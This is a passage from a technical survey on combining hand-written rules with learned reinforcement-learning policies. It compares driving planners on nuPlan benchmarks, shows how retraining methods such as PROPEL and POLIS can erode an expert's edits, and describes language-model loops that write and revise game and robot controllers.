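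The network learns its correction for a particular hand-written controller, h. If the expert later edits h to brake at −4 instead of −3, the network still adds the correction it learned for the old version, so the expert will probably need to retrain it.

### Gates

A gate leaves both parts intact and selects between them. The gate function g may be a hand-written test, a trained network or a calculation that scores each part's proposal. Priority order is the special case where g is the rule's own condition. The Tennis edit joined two learned programs with a single test as the gate.

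The gate g determines which part acts, so the policy is only as reliable as g. If each part satisfies a limit on its actions, such as "never accelerate above 2", the combination does too. Safety over time is harder to guarantee, because a plan that is safe when one part carries it out to the end may become dangerous if the other takes over halfway.

A network trained behind a gate learns only from the states the gate sends it and the situations the hand-written rules leave it in. Changing the gate afterwards exposes the network to unfamiliar states. A designer can avoid this dependence by training the network on the whole task before adding the gate, but then the network never adapts to the hand-written rules.

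### Rules against learning on the road

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) directly compares rules, networks and mixtures of the two as planners for self-driving cars. It tests them in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each planner receives a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, and drives for 15 seconds. A driving score from 0 to 100 rewards progress, comfort, legal speeds and staying safely clear of collisions. Causing a crash usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero. A separate prediction score measures how closely the planner's proposed path matches the human driver's.

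The table gives results on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. Scores were within four points of these when the traffic replayed the recording instead.

| Planner | Type | Driving | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 86 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 38 |
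| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules plus a learned correction | 92 | 84 |

IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, was more than twenty years old and still beat every learned planner at driving. It follows the centre of its lane and sets its acceleration with one formula:

```
acceleration = A * ( 1 − (v/v0)^d − (m/gap)² )
```

The car's speed is v, the target speed is v0 and the safety margin is m. An engineer picks the constants A and d. With A = 1, d = 4, v = 10, v0 = 15 and m = 10 metres, the car accelerates at about 0.55 when the gap is 20 metres and brakes at about 0.76 when the gap is 8 metres.

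PDM-Closed runs 15 versions of this rule, combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each for four seconds, assuming everyone else keeps a constant speed and direction, and picks the one with the highest score. An override rule applies an emergency brake if even the best plan would lead to a collision within two seconds. Part of its lead may come from its scoring formula, which closely resembles nuPlan's own.

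PDM-Hybrid is a residual policy that adds a learned correction only to planned positions more than two seconds ahead. The simulator steers by the first two seconds of each plan, so the correction raises the prediction score from 42 to 84 without affecting the car's movements. When Dauner and colleagues applied the correction to the whole plan, the driving score fell by more than a third, from 92 to 58, even though the underlying rules were good. Their network was trained to match recorded human paths, whereas the robots' residual policies were trained on the consequences of their corrections.

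### Planners from 2025 and 2026

Learned planners have since caught up on Val14. The table shows driving scores with reactive traffic. interPlan is a set of 80 unusual scenarios, such as construction zones and crashed cars. The last column comes from *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested planners without retraining on 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco. These scenarios have many more pedestrians and cyclists than those in nuPlan.

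| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 82.4 | 24.7 | 49.4 |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned from reward | 93.8 | – | – |
| CaRL | Learned from reward | 93.1 | – | 70.3 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.1 | – | 63.0 |
| FlowDrive* | Imitation plus rules | 93.0 | 44.1 | – |
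| Mosaic | Gate over PDM-Closed and FlowDrive* | 94.2 | 54.1 | – |

How a planner learns seems to matter more than whether it learns. Planners that only imitate human drivers still trail PDM-Closed on Val14, while those that learn from reward match or beat it. (CaRL's exact score is uncertain, as another published figure is 90.6.) In the new cities, CaRL led PDM-Closed by 20 points. PDM-Closed's cautious hand-written rules often left the car stuck. In reactive traffic, it covered only about half the distance that the human driver did, while CaRL covered 84%. However, PDM-Closed avoided causing a collision in 90% of scenarios, against 84% for CaRL.

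PLUTO's result is less stable. It scored 63 in the new cities when other cars reacted to it and 37 when they replayed recordings, so whether it beats PDM-Closed depends on how the other cars are simulated.

Mosaic scores highest on both Val14 and interPlan. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combined three of the designs without retraining either planner:

1. A check rejects any plan that would cause a collision within two seconds.
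2. A gate scores the plans that are left and picks the best.
3. If both plans fail the check, an override rule brakes hard in a straight line.

The gate multiplies together a plan's scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and making progress, then multiplies the result by a weighted average of finer measures. A zero on any of these four scores rules the plan out. PDM-Closed had the better plan in 28.8% of time steps and FlowDrive* in 18.6%. The rest were ties, which go to FlowDrive* by design.

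Le Large and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Mosaic caused 40 collisions on Val14 without the check and 16 with it. Each planner alone had caused 25 with its original emergency brake, which worked only below 5 metres per second. With Mosaic's check, which works at any speed and brakes about twice as hard, PDM-Closed caused 17 and FlowDrive* caused 15. The safety gain therefore came from a better hand-written rule, and the gate added nothing to it.

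The gate improved the driving. In interPlan's scenarios with crashed cars, each planner scored 0 on its own, while Mosaic scored 29.8 by switching between them, although there were only ten such scenarios. But in four of the 14 scenario types on Val14, switching made Mosaic score lower than the better of its two planners, by up to 2.4 points.

Mosaic's check resembles a shield but gives a weaker guarantee. It tests each plan against a single forecast, in which all other road users keep a constant speed and direction, rather than against everything they might do. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 remaining collisions to that forecast and to errors in the recorded positions. They consider ten others unavoidable for any planner and the last two wrongly blamed on the car.

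Rankings on these tests can be misleading. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that Val14 consists mostly of basic driving, and that Test14-hard, another popular set, contains the scenarios where PDM-Closed did worst. That selection makes rules in general look weaker than they are. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a newer rule-based planner that beats PDM-Closed and several recent hybrids by replanning its route as it drives. Hybrid scores also don't measure how much the network contributed, so *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves planners that rely heavily on rule-based repair out of its comparison.

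All these tests give the planner perfect knowledge of its surroundings. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) removed that advantage by testing planners inside UniAD, a driving system whose networks detect objects in camera images, predict how they will move and plan a path. Look kept the detection and prediction but replaced the planner with 16 combinations of textbook methods. On 436 scenarios in a photorealistic simulator, nine of the 16 beat UniAD's own planner and seven did worse. The best scored 41.8 against UniAD's 32.0, though a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9.

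UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in its way in 31 of 80 runs, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. The textbook planner treats such a car as an obstacle and plans a path around it. When another car steered straight at the vehicle, the two planners scored about the same, 12.9 for the textbook planner and 13.9 for UniAD's. The textbook planner checks its path against UniAD's predictions, which didn't include the other car's turn.

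## What happens to an edit when learning resumes?

People often want to keep training a policy after editing it, because its surroundings have changed or because the rest of the policy could still improve. Further training optimizes the reward, which may be unrelated to the reason for the edit. It tends to keep edits that raise the reward and remove those that lower it. For example, the Seaquest rule that sends the submarine up with its first diver probably lowers the score, so training is likely to remove it if it is free to change the rule. An edit that doesn't affect the reward can drift, because training doesn't correct changes to it.

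What happens to an edit also depends on how the learner changes the policy. MORL copies the edited program into a neural network and trains the network. PROPEL adds a neural network to the program, trains the network, and then writes a new program that imitates the two combined. POLIS rewrites the lines of the program directly.

### Copying the edited program into a network

Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, proposed MORL as a cycle:

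1. Extract a program from a trained network, using a method such as VIPER.
2. Repair the program, by hand or with an automatic tool.
3. Train a new network to imitate the repaired program.
4. Train that network further on the reward, then return to step 1.

They tried the repair, the copying and the further training once, on a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 200. They began with a decision tree that dropped the pole after about nine time steps. They changed some of its values so that the cart moved in the direction the pole was leaning, which produced a much better program, and more changes produced a perfect one. The table gives average scores.

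| Program | Score of the program | Score of its network copy | Copy after brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.28 | 10.64 | 38.65 |
| Partly repaired | 104.0 | 66 | 79.03 |
| Well repaired | 200.0 | 185 | 176.8 |

The partly repaired program lost 38 points when it was copied, more than a third of its score, and training recovered only 13 of them. The well repaired program lost 15 points in copying and another 8 in training, so running it as it is works better than running the final network in its row. Only the original program gained at both steps, and it started with a very low score.

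The copying loss is probably avoidable. Bhupatiraju and colleagues used simple imitation, and they expect more efficient methods to copy the program faster. DAgger would suit this task, since running the program gives its action in any state the network reaches, with very little computation.

The second loss is small and may be noise, but it resembles the early drop that Silver and colleagues saw with residual policies. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) describes such early losses as recurring. The brief training here was 25 rounds of ten attempts each. In runs ten times as long, the network copied from the original program took about ten times as long to approach the best score as networks copied from repaired programs. So the repair gave the learner a head start, even though the copies lost some of its benefit.

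Bhupatiraju and colleagues designed the repairs themselves, for a task with a well-known solution, so their results don't show that reading an extracted program helps people find a repair. They also didn't extract a program from the final network to check whether the repair was still there. In CartPole the repair more or less has to survive, because any policy that balances the pole must usually push the cart towards the side where the pole leans. Further training could remove an edit that the reward doesn't depend on.

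### Adding a network, then rewriting the program

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL as a successor to the method behind the racing-car programs of 2018. It starts with a program π, which can be hand-written, and repeats two steps:

```
update:    h(s) = π(s) + λ*f(s)      train the network f; leave π alone
project:   π  ←  a program whose actions are close to those of h
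```

During the update, the combined policy h is a residual policy, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, scales down the network's correction. Each training step changes the network as follows:

```
f  ←  f − η*λ*∇J(π + λ*f)
```

J is the policy's total cost, which is the negative of the reward. ∇J is the direction that increases the cost fastest, so the network moves the opposite way, and η sets the step size.

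For the projection, the computer synthesises a program that imitates h, using DAgger with h as the oracle. Rajabpour and colleagues explain that this has an advantage over copying an ordinary oracle because PROPEL keeps the network from becoming too different from anything a program can express.

A hand edit is safe during the update but not during the projection, which may replace any line. Small corrections can also add up. Take the earlier rule that makes a car brake at 3 metres per second squared, and suppose that the network's output can't exceed 5 and λ is 0.2. The network can then weaken the braking by at most 1 per round. If the reward favours speed, three rounds could go like this:

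```
round 1:   −3 + 0.2*5 = −2      the new program brakes at 2
round 2:   −2 + 0.2*5 = −1      the new program brakes at 1
round 3:   −1 + 0.2*5 =  0      the new program doesn't brake
```

Thus λ limits how far the policy can move in one round, but not how far it can move in total.

PROPEL comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the rounds produce programs π₁ to π_T, and π* is the best program the language allows, then on average

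```
[J(π₁) + ... + J(π_T)] / T  −  J(π*)   =   O( σ*sqrt(1/T + ε) + β )
```

The left side is how much worse the programs perform than the best one. The O means "at most a constant times". Here σ is the noise in the estimates of ∇J, β is their systematic error, and ε is how far each new program may be from the best imitation of h. With more rounds, 1/T shrinks towards zero. The other errors leave a gap, but they don't build up from round to round.

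The proof assumes that J is *convex*, which means that the cost of a blend of two policies is never higher than the same blend of their costs. This assumption fails in driving, where a car can safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths hits it. The guarantee also doesn't protect an expert's rule, because π* is the program with the lowest cost. If the rule raises the cost, a learner has to weaken it to get closer to π*.

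Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five tracks in a racing simulator, 25 times on each. The starting program was a simple hand-written controller that drove slowly and never crashed. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash. A dash means that more than half the runs crashed.

| Driver | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
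|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| PROPEL, short program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL, decision tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |
| PROPEL, short program, started from a network | 98 (12%) | 108 (8%) | 140 (48%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| Neural network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |

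PROPEL made the hand-written controller much faster, cutting its lap time on G-Track by more than two thirds. But the learned programs crashed in 4% to 36% of runs, while the original controller never crashed. It probably avoided crashes by driving slowly, and the reward favours speed.

The expert's knowledge still mattered. When PROPEL started from a trained network, its short programs crashed in 68% and 92% of runs on the two hardest tracks, compared with 16% on both when it started from the hand-written controller. The lap times don't show how much of the controller's text remained in the final programs. The controller helped get learning started, but an expert who wrote it to prevent crashes would not be pleased with these results.

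### Rewriting the program line by line

POLIS (Program Optimization with Locally Improving Search) needs no combined policy, because it works on the text itself. Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Improve My Code?*, designed it to improve a program that a person has already written. Its main loop is short:

```
repeat until no line can be improved or time runs out:
    for each line of the program:
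        search for a better replacement, leaving the other lines alone
        keep the replacement if it raises the program's score
```

The search starts with the smallest pieces of code and combines them into larger ones. Playing full games with every candidate would take too long, so POLIS first checks how often each candidate agrees with a trained neural network in 400 game situations where the choice of action matters most. It then plays full games with only the 20 candidates that agree most often. Neither test measures whether a new line still does what the person wanted the old one to do.

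Abdollahi and colleagues tried POLIS on programs by 27 people, recruited mainly from computing science students. Each had an hour, including tutorials and a chance to play the game, and earned $15 to $25 depending on the program's score. Twelve wrote programs for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently without wasting fuel. The other 15 wrote programs for Highway, in which a car earns points for driving fast, staying in the right-hand lane and avoiding collisions. POLIS then ran ten times on each person's best program.

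The average score went up for all 27 programs, but by very different amounts. The table shows five of them.

| Program | Lines of code | Score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, largest final score | 52 | −21.5 | 252.9 |
| Lunar Lander, participant 4 | 9 | −125.1 | −124.0 |
| Lunar Lander, participant 5 | 14 | −125.1 | −122.7 |
| Highway, weakest at the start | 40 | 5.1 | 35.7 |
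| Highway, strongest at the start | 13 | 35.7 | 37.1 |

For participants 4 and 5, POLIS made about one change per run, and at least one run ended with the original score. Abdollahi and colleagues suspect that POLIS can't improve a program when several lines have to change at once.

One of their other tests shows how this can happen. They gave POLIS a faulty program from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. It should turn a list of numbers into running totals, so 4, 3, 6 should become 4, 7, 13. The program added the wrong numbers and also stopped one step early. If the list of results starts out as zeros, its repair goes through these stages:

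| Version | Output | Correct lists | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 9, 0 | 0 | 3 + 2 + 13 = 18 |
| Addition fixed | 4, 7, 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 13 = 13 |
| Loop fixed too | 4, 7, 13 | 1 | 0 |

POLIS failed when its score counted correct lists, because fixing the addition alone did not raise the score. It succeeded when the score measured the total error. The same problem can affect an expert's edit. If the edit improves the score only together with a change elsewhere, a learner that evaluates one line at a time may undo it before making the other change.

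On Highway, POLIS raised the average score over all participants from 16.2 to 35.7. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that the new programs often keep most of their original structure, so the participants who wrote them should still be able to follow them. But the programs seem to have ended up driving in much the same way. For nine of the 15, the lowest score in ten runs was exactly 34.64, although their starting scores ranged from 5.1 to 29.0.

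### A higher score and a different driver

Abdollahi and colleagues print one Highway program before and after POLIS improved it. The versions below replace the numbered inputs with descriptive names. `near` is the nearest car, `other` is another car on the road, and the three lanes are at positions 0, 4 and 8 from left to right. The dots stand for the same test applied to `other`.

```
# before: average score 6.8
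if (near.lane == my.lane and near.lane - my.lane > 200) or ...:
    SLOW_DOWN
elif (near.lane == my.lane and near.lane - my.lane <= 200) or ...:
    if my.lane == 4:
        if other.lane < 4:   GO_RIGHT
        else:                GO_LEFT
    else:                    GO_LEFT
else:                        SPEED_UP

# after: average score 39.0
if my.lane != 0 and my.sideways_speed != 0:
    SLOW_DOWN
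elif near.lane == my.lane or other.lane == my.lane:
    if near.lane == my.lane:
        if my.lane < 7.93:   GO_RIGHT
        else:                GO_LEFT
    else:                    GO_RIGHT
else:                        DO_NOTHING
```

In the original, the first test can never be true. When two cars are in the same lane, their lane positions differ by 0, which is not more than 200, so the car never slowed down. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, the participant probably wanted it to slow down for a car in its own lane. 200 looks like a distance along the road, so the participant may have subtracted the wrong pair of inputs. Someone who noticed this could correct the subtraction without changing the strategy.

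POLIS changed the strategy instead. The new program slows down while the car is changing lanes, and it never speeds up. When another car is in its lane, it moves right if it can. The participant's pay depended on the score, so this was a good result. But if "slow down for a car in your lane" had been a safety rule, the program would have broken it even as the score rose from 6.8 to 39.0. Someone skimming the program would have been reassured, because `SLOW_DOWN` is still its first action. To find the problem, they would have to put another car in the same lane and check whether the program slows down.

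### Freezing the edit

The most direct way to protect an edit is to prevent the learner from changing the edited lines. In POLIS, the loop would only need to skip them. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) freezes a larger part of a program that plays a survival game. The code for navigation, memory and crafting stays fixed, while a list of rules in priority order can change when the goal does. To check that splitting the program hasn't changed its behavior, the researchers require the old and new versions to choose the same action at every step over a large set of games. An expert could also do the reverse, freezing a few rules and letting the learner change the rest. When a language model rewrites the program, a developer can mark regions of code as off limits.

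Freezing a rule's text doesn't always preserve its effect. If the learner inserts a line above `if gap < 10: return -3`, and the new line returns an action first, the frozen rule doesn't run. An override rule therefore has to keep both its wording and its place at the top of the program. Freezing also preserves the expert's mistakes. In the Highway program, freezing the first line would have kept the test that could never be true.

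### Penalising departures from the edit

A penalty lets training revise an edit when there is enough reward to gain. The choice of penalty matters most for rules that the policy seldom uses. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found this with the dungeon game NetHack in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They started with a network that earlier researchers had trained to imitate AutoAscend, a bot that follows hand-written rules, and it scored just over 5,000 points. When they trained it further on the game's reward alone, its performance fell and never recovered. When they also penalised it for acting differently from its starting version, its score passed 10,000.

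The network spent most of its early training on the first level of the dungeon. The same weights also controlled its play on deeper levels, so adjustments for the first level damaged skills it wasn't using, and it had lost those skills by the time it got further down. A hand-written rule for emergencies could be lost in the same way once someone copies it into a network.

Wołczyk and colleagues compared three penalties:

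```
on weights:          sum over all weights i of   F_i * (change in weight i)²
on visited states:   average of D(s) over states the current policy reaches
on stored states:    average of D(s) over states saved before training
```

F_i estimates how important weight i is to the old policy. D(s) is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how much the old and new policies' action probabilities differ in state s and is zero if they are the same.

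The penalty on visited states gave the highest NetHack scores, but it was less effective at preserving the ability to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deep in the dungeon, because the network didn't reach the puzzle early in training. The penalty on stored states worked better there because the network kept practising the puzzle. In another task, a robot that could already do the last two of four stages learned to complete all four in 80% of attempts with the penalty on stored states. Training without a penalty worked no better than starting from scratch.

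Stored data also affect how long human corrections last. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) measured how often a robot took one user's preferred route, compared with a robot that had never learned from that user. The difference began at 66 percentage points. After further training without the user, it dropped to 2 points if the researchers had deleted the user's corrections from the training data, and to 18 if they had kept them. With still more training, it fell to 10 even with the corrections kept. The researchers wanted to remove the user's influence, but an expert who wants an edit to last can keep its examples in the training data.

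Some kinds of training cause less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that language models and robot policies forget more when their behaviour on a new task moves further from the original, again measured by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning on a model's own current behaviour tended to move it less than training on fixed examples. This should help preserve unrelated rules, but it doesn't protect an edit if undoing it would raise the reward.

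Wołczyk and colleagues warn that a penalty can also hold back improvement if the starting policy is poor, and that it may be hard to tell which states to protect. Identifying those states should be easier with a hand-written rule, because the rule's condition defines where it applies. An editor could generate states that meet the condition and penalise changes only there.

### Keeping the rule outside the learner

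An expert's rule can also remain in separate code that training doesn't change. *CueLearner* (2025) does this with human corrections, using them to train a separate module that adjusts the policy's actions without changing the policy's weights. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes the best case for this approach, proving that a learner behind a suitable safety filter can still reach the best safe policy. The filter must prevent every violation, restrict the learner as little as possible, and stay on after training.

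Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to reach their goals without hitting one another. During training, a filter replaced unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones. When the researchers switched the filter off, a policy trained with a standard method collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had hidden the results of the unsafe actions the policy proposed and kept the robots out of near-collisions.

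Gadipudi and colleagues responded by teaching the policy the rule. They trained it on the safe actions that the robots had actually carried out. They also created artificial near-collision states, ran the filter on each, and trained the policy to reproduce the filter's action. After this training, robots that sensed only their nearby surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter. Policies that received the whole scene did worse, with collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes. The method is close to rehearsing a hand-written rule inside its firing region, so the results are good evidence that rehearsal can work, at least when the rule can supply a correct action for any state.

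For most edits, leaving the rule in place is simpler. Distillation makes more sense when the rule is too slow or requires information that the finished policy won't have. The filter here required every robot's position and proposed action, and it took 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, compared with 0.6 milliseconds per robot for the learned policy.

### Reapplying and retesting the edit

When none of these protections is practical, a person can let training change the program and then reapply the edit. An override rule is easy to reapply because it goes at the top and depends only on its inputs keeping their names. A changed cutoff in the middle of a tree is harder to reapply because the retrained tree may not contain that test.

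Preserving the edit's purpose may be enough. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes REVEL, a system based on PROPEL that does this. REVEL starts with a hand-written program g and a proof that g is safe, and uses g as a shield for a neural network. After training the network, it writes a new g that imitates the combined policy, accepting only programs it can prove safe. Updating g did better than keeping the original on four of ten tasks. In a cruise-control task, the version with the original g was the first to slow down behind another car. The version that updated g lost the expert's cautious timing, closing the gap faster and braking later, but it still followed the rule against crashing.

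The repeated proofs take a lot of time. On eight of the ten tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time producing new safe programs. As with other shields, the proofs also depend on an accurate model, and Anderson and colleagues warn that a mistake in the model or the safety rule can give users false confidence.

A cheaper test is to run the new program and compare its reward with the old one's. Ringer and Tokic do this while pruning decision trees, and keep a record of every change they accept. Their method tries to remove the least-used branches first, and accepts the smaller tree if

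```
new reward  ≥  original reward − Δ,      where Δ = δ * |original reward|
```

This test applies to the first round. Later rounds can allow larger total losses, down to a fixed minimum. The editor chooses the tolerance δ. A branch that an expert added for emergencies is an early candidate for removal because it is seldom used. If it prevents a loss of 100 points in one game out of 200, removing it lowers the average by half a point. One of Ringer and Tokic's trees for a lunar lander averaged 236.5 points, so even a tolerance of 1% would allow a drop of 2.4. Individual results varied so much (standard deviation 95.5) that a half-point drop would be almost impossible to detect anyway.

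An edit like this needs its own test, which puts the policy in the situation the expert had in mind and checks its action. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that most work on human feedback studies how a system learns from people, and much less examines how people can tell whether their feedback improved the policy.

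## What changes when a language model writes and revises the program?

POLIS keeps a new line whenever it raises the score, regardless of the old line's purpose. A large language model can also respond to a person's reasons. If someone asks it to "slow down for a car in your own lane", it can look for the lines that control braking and rewrite them.

In a forerunner, *Code as Policies* (2023), Liang and colleagues used a language model to turn ordinary-language commands into robot code that called ready-made functions for perceiving objects and moving the robot. *RoboInspector* (2025) examines unreliable code from such systems. The researchers repaired a failure by giving the model the faulty program and a diagnosis, then asking it to write the program again.

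Newer systems repeat this cycle many times:

1. The model reads a list of the available inputs and actions, and writes a controller in ordinary code.
2. The computer runs the controller and records what happened.
3. The model reads the record next to its own code and writes a revision.
4. The computer runs the revision and stores the best version so far.

A person can contribute starting code, corrections in plain language, or limits on what the model may change. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) argues that many hand-written rules worked well enough but took too much effort to maintain, and that coding agents (language models that can edit files and run programs) reduce that effort.

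### A controller rewritten after every game

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed and colleagues ran this loop on six Atari games with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The model received the position, size and speed of each object on the screen, but not the game's rules or a demonstration. It could write 20 versions per run, and each version played one game.

An early Pong controller steered the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. After reading the record of a game, the model changed two settings. Simplified, the revision was:

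```
# before: score -8
target_y  = ball.y
tolerance = 8

# after: score +18
target_y  = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
tolerance = 4
```

`ball.dy` is the number of pixels the ball moves down the screen per time step. Suppose the ball and the paddle are both at vertical position 100 and the ball is moving down by 3. The old program keeps the paddle still because it is already level with the ball. The new one moves it down toward 115. Because both settings changed together, the jump in score doesn't show how much each contributed.

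The final program is short enough to edit, but its comments are unreliable. One describes a prediction about ten steps ahead, whereas the code uses five. Another describes holding the paddle in the centre when there is no ball, but the code leaves it wherever it is. The Flappy Bird controller that Ahmed and colleagues print has a different trap for editors, in three places:

```
if bird_dy > 1.5:
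    return "noop"
return "noop"
```

The bird does nothing whether or not the test is true, so changing 1.5 to another number has no effect.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the method with ReAct, in which a language model picks every action during play. They also compared it with WorldCoder, in which a language model writes a simulator of the game and a planner uses the simulator to search for good actions. Finally, they trained neural networks with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method.

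| Method | Pong score | Median time to choose an action |
|---|---|---|
| Code to Control | +18 | 11.4 microseconds |
| ReAct | −17 | 1.29 seconds |
| WorldCoder | −19 | 46 milliseconds |
| PPO, 20 million game steps | above +18 | 76.5 microseconds |

The written controllers beat ReAct and WorldCoder on all six games. They also beat PPO on three, even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps. Running once on each of the six games took a total of 120 model calls and 487,000 tokens (word fragments). The Pong program took seven calls and 25,312 game steps. The scores somewhat overstate typical performance, because each is the median over three runs of the best single game in each run.

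Revisions often made the program worse. Of 360 games, 72% scored below the best earlier game in the same run, and 28% scored more than a quarter below the game just before. Luck probably accounts for some of this, because each version played only once. No program crashed or chose an invalid action, so only the score revealed a bad revision. The best version typically came around the fifth game, and a loop that returned its latest program would often have discarded it.

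Ahmed and colleagues save the best version of the program but always revise the latest one, even if it is worse. *HuGo* (2026) applies a similar loop to humanoid robots but revises the best program so far. The language model proposes a small change, and if that doesn't help, it tries a different change to the same program, with the failed attempt included in its prompt. After three failures in a row, the process stops and returns the best program.

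A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version can discard an expert's edit. If version 5 has the highest score and someone adds a safety rule to version 8, the loop may still return version 5, without the rule. To prevent this, the editor would have to restart the record of best scores after the edit or reject every version that lacks the rule.

### Who sets the numbers?

In the Atari games, the model also chose numerical constants such as the 5 in the Pong program. For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues divided the work. A language model wrote 14 quantities that might be useful, such as forward speed or the tilt of the body, and a search fitted a weight for each quantity and motor:

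```
motor_i = w_i1 * term_1 + ... + w_i14 * term_14
```

The program first scales the terms, then limits the result to what the motor can do. The search tries small random changes to the weights and moves the weights in directions that raise the reward. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the fitted controller covered about 212 metres in 1,000 time steps.

This program is harder to edit than the Pong program. HalfCheetah has six motors, so there are 84 weights, and someone who wants the robot to lean forward less can find the term for tilt, but there is no one number to change. Sometimes the reward needs editing instead of the program. A humanoid controller scored 473 points even though it ended up 0.44 metres behind where it started, because the reward gave it points for every step it stayed upright.

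### The model outlines and a search fills the gap

Language models can be poor at finding unusual solutions. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* pairs one with an exhaustive search, a method its researchers call *agentic sketching*. The coding agent writes a sketch such as this one, in slightly tidied notation:

```
if empty:
    if amAttacker:  goto target
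    else:           GAP
else:               use
```

The agent sends this outline to the search with a size limit for the missing piece. It can also rule out useless pieces. For example, testing `amAttacker` again is useless because the program reaches the missing piece only when `amAttacker` is false. The search tries every permitted piece up to the limit, runs the completed programs in the game and returns the best program. The agent then keeps the outline, changes it or requests a larger search.

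The researchers gave each method 20 minutes on each of 14 games, with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model. The scores below are relative to search alone.

| Method | Average score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Search alone | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 |

In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then collects it. The search found that the mouse should circle the button until there is plenty of cheese, rather than run back and forth. The agent working alone missed this strategy, apparently because it settled on a narrower plan too early.

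Agentic sketching did better than neural networks trained with PPO on ten of the 14 games, but the networks had a higher average score, mostly because of big wins in two games. In one of those two, the network pressed a button faster than the small programming language allowed.

The advantage for a game designer is that the result is a short script. The designer supplies a reward and a simulator, and can then change one rule while keeping the rest of a character's style. For example, one script steers a robot through a maze by following long open paths, but it can get stuck in wide dead ends, so a designer could add a rule for those. The language contains only one number, 2.5, which programs can double or multiply, so the search can't tune a distance or a delay. That tuning would suit a person. However, the researchers report no test with designers, so we don't know whether the scripts are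 easy to edit in practice.

### Instructions from people who don't program

*InterPReT* builds a program from laypeople's instructions and fits the program's parameters to their demonstrations. To write the program, a language model lists the relevant inputs, describes a strategy in English, plans the calculations and then writes the code.

In a test of this, 34 people each taught a simulated racing car to drive. Of these, 29 had little or no experience developing AI. Half the participants used InterPReT, and the other half only gave demonstrations, which were used to train an ordinary neural network. Everyone could test and retrain the car as often as they liked, and earned up to $5 extra for a fast car.

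The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the track used for teaching, with average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6. The InterPReT group needed about 5,500 demonstration samples, compared with 9,700 for the other group. Its cars were about 8 points faster on new tracks and from awkward starting positions, and 11 points faster when the researchers disturbed the controls.

The researchers then reused the InterPReT group's data to test whether the instructions mattered. Cars did worse when the model designed the program without the instructions, and also when it used them only to choose inputs for an ordinary network. So both the instructions and the program's structure helped.

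Participants could read the English description of the strategy. One description mentioned a variable called `border`, which indicates a sharp corner, and a participant then asked for maximum speed when "border<0.4". The new code contained exactly that test, so the participant came close to editing the program by hand without ever opening it.

The model writes its description of the program before the code, so a participant who reads only the description won't know if the code departs from it. Each new instruction also makes the model redesign the whole program from the full list of instructions, so a request about corners could change how the car steers on a straight. Instructions can't extend the car's driving beyond what participants demonstrate. If someone says "go fast" while driving slowly, training treats that slow speed as fast.

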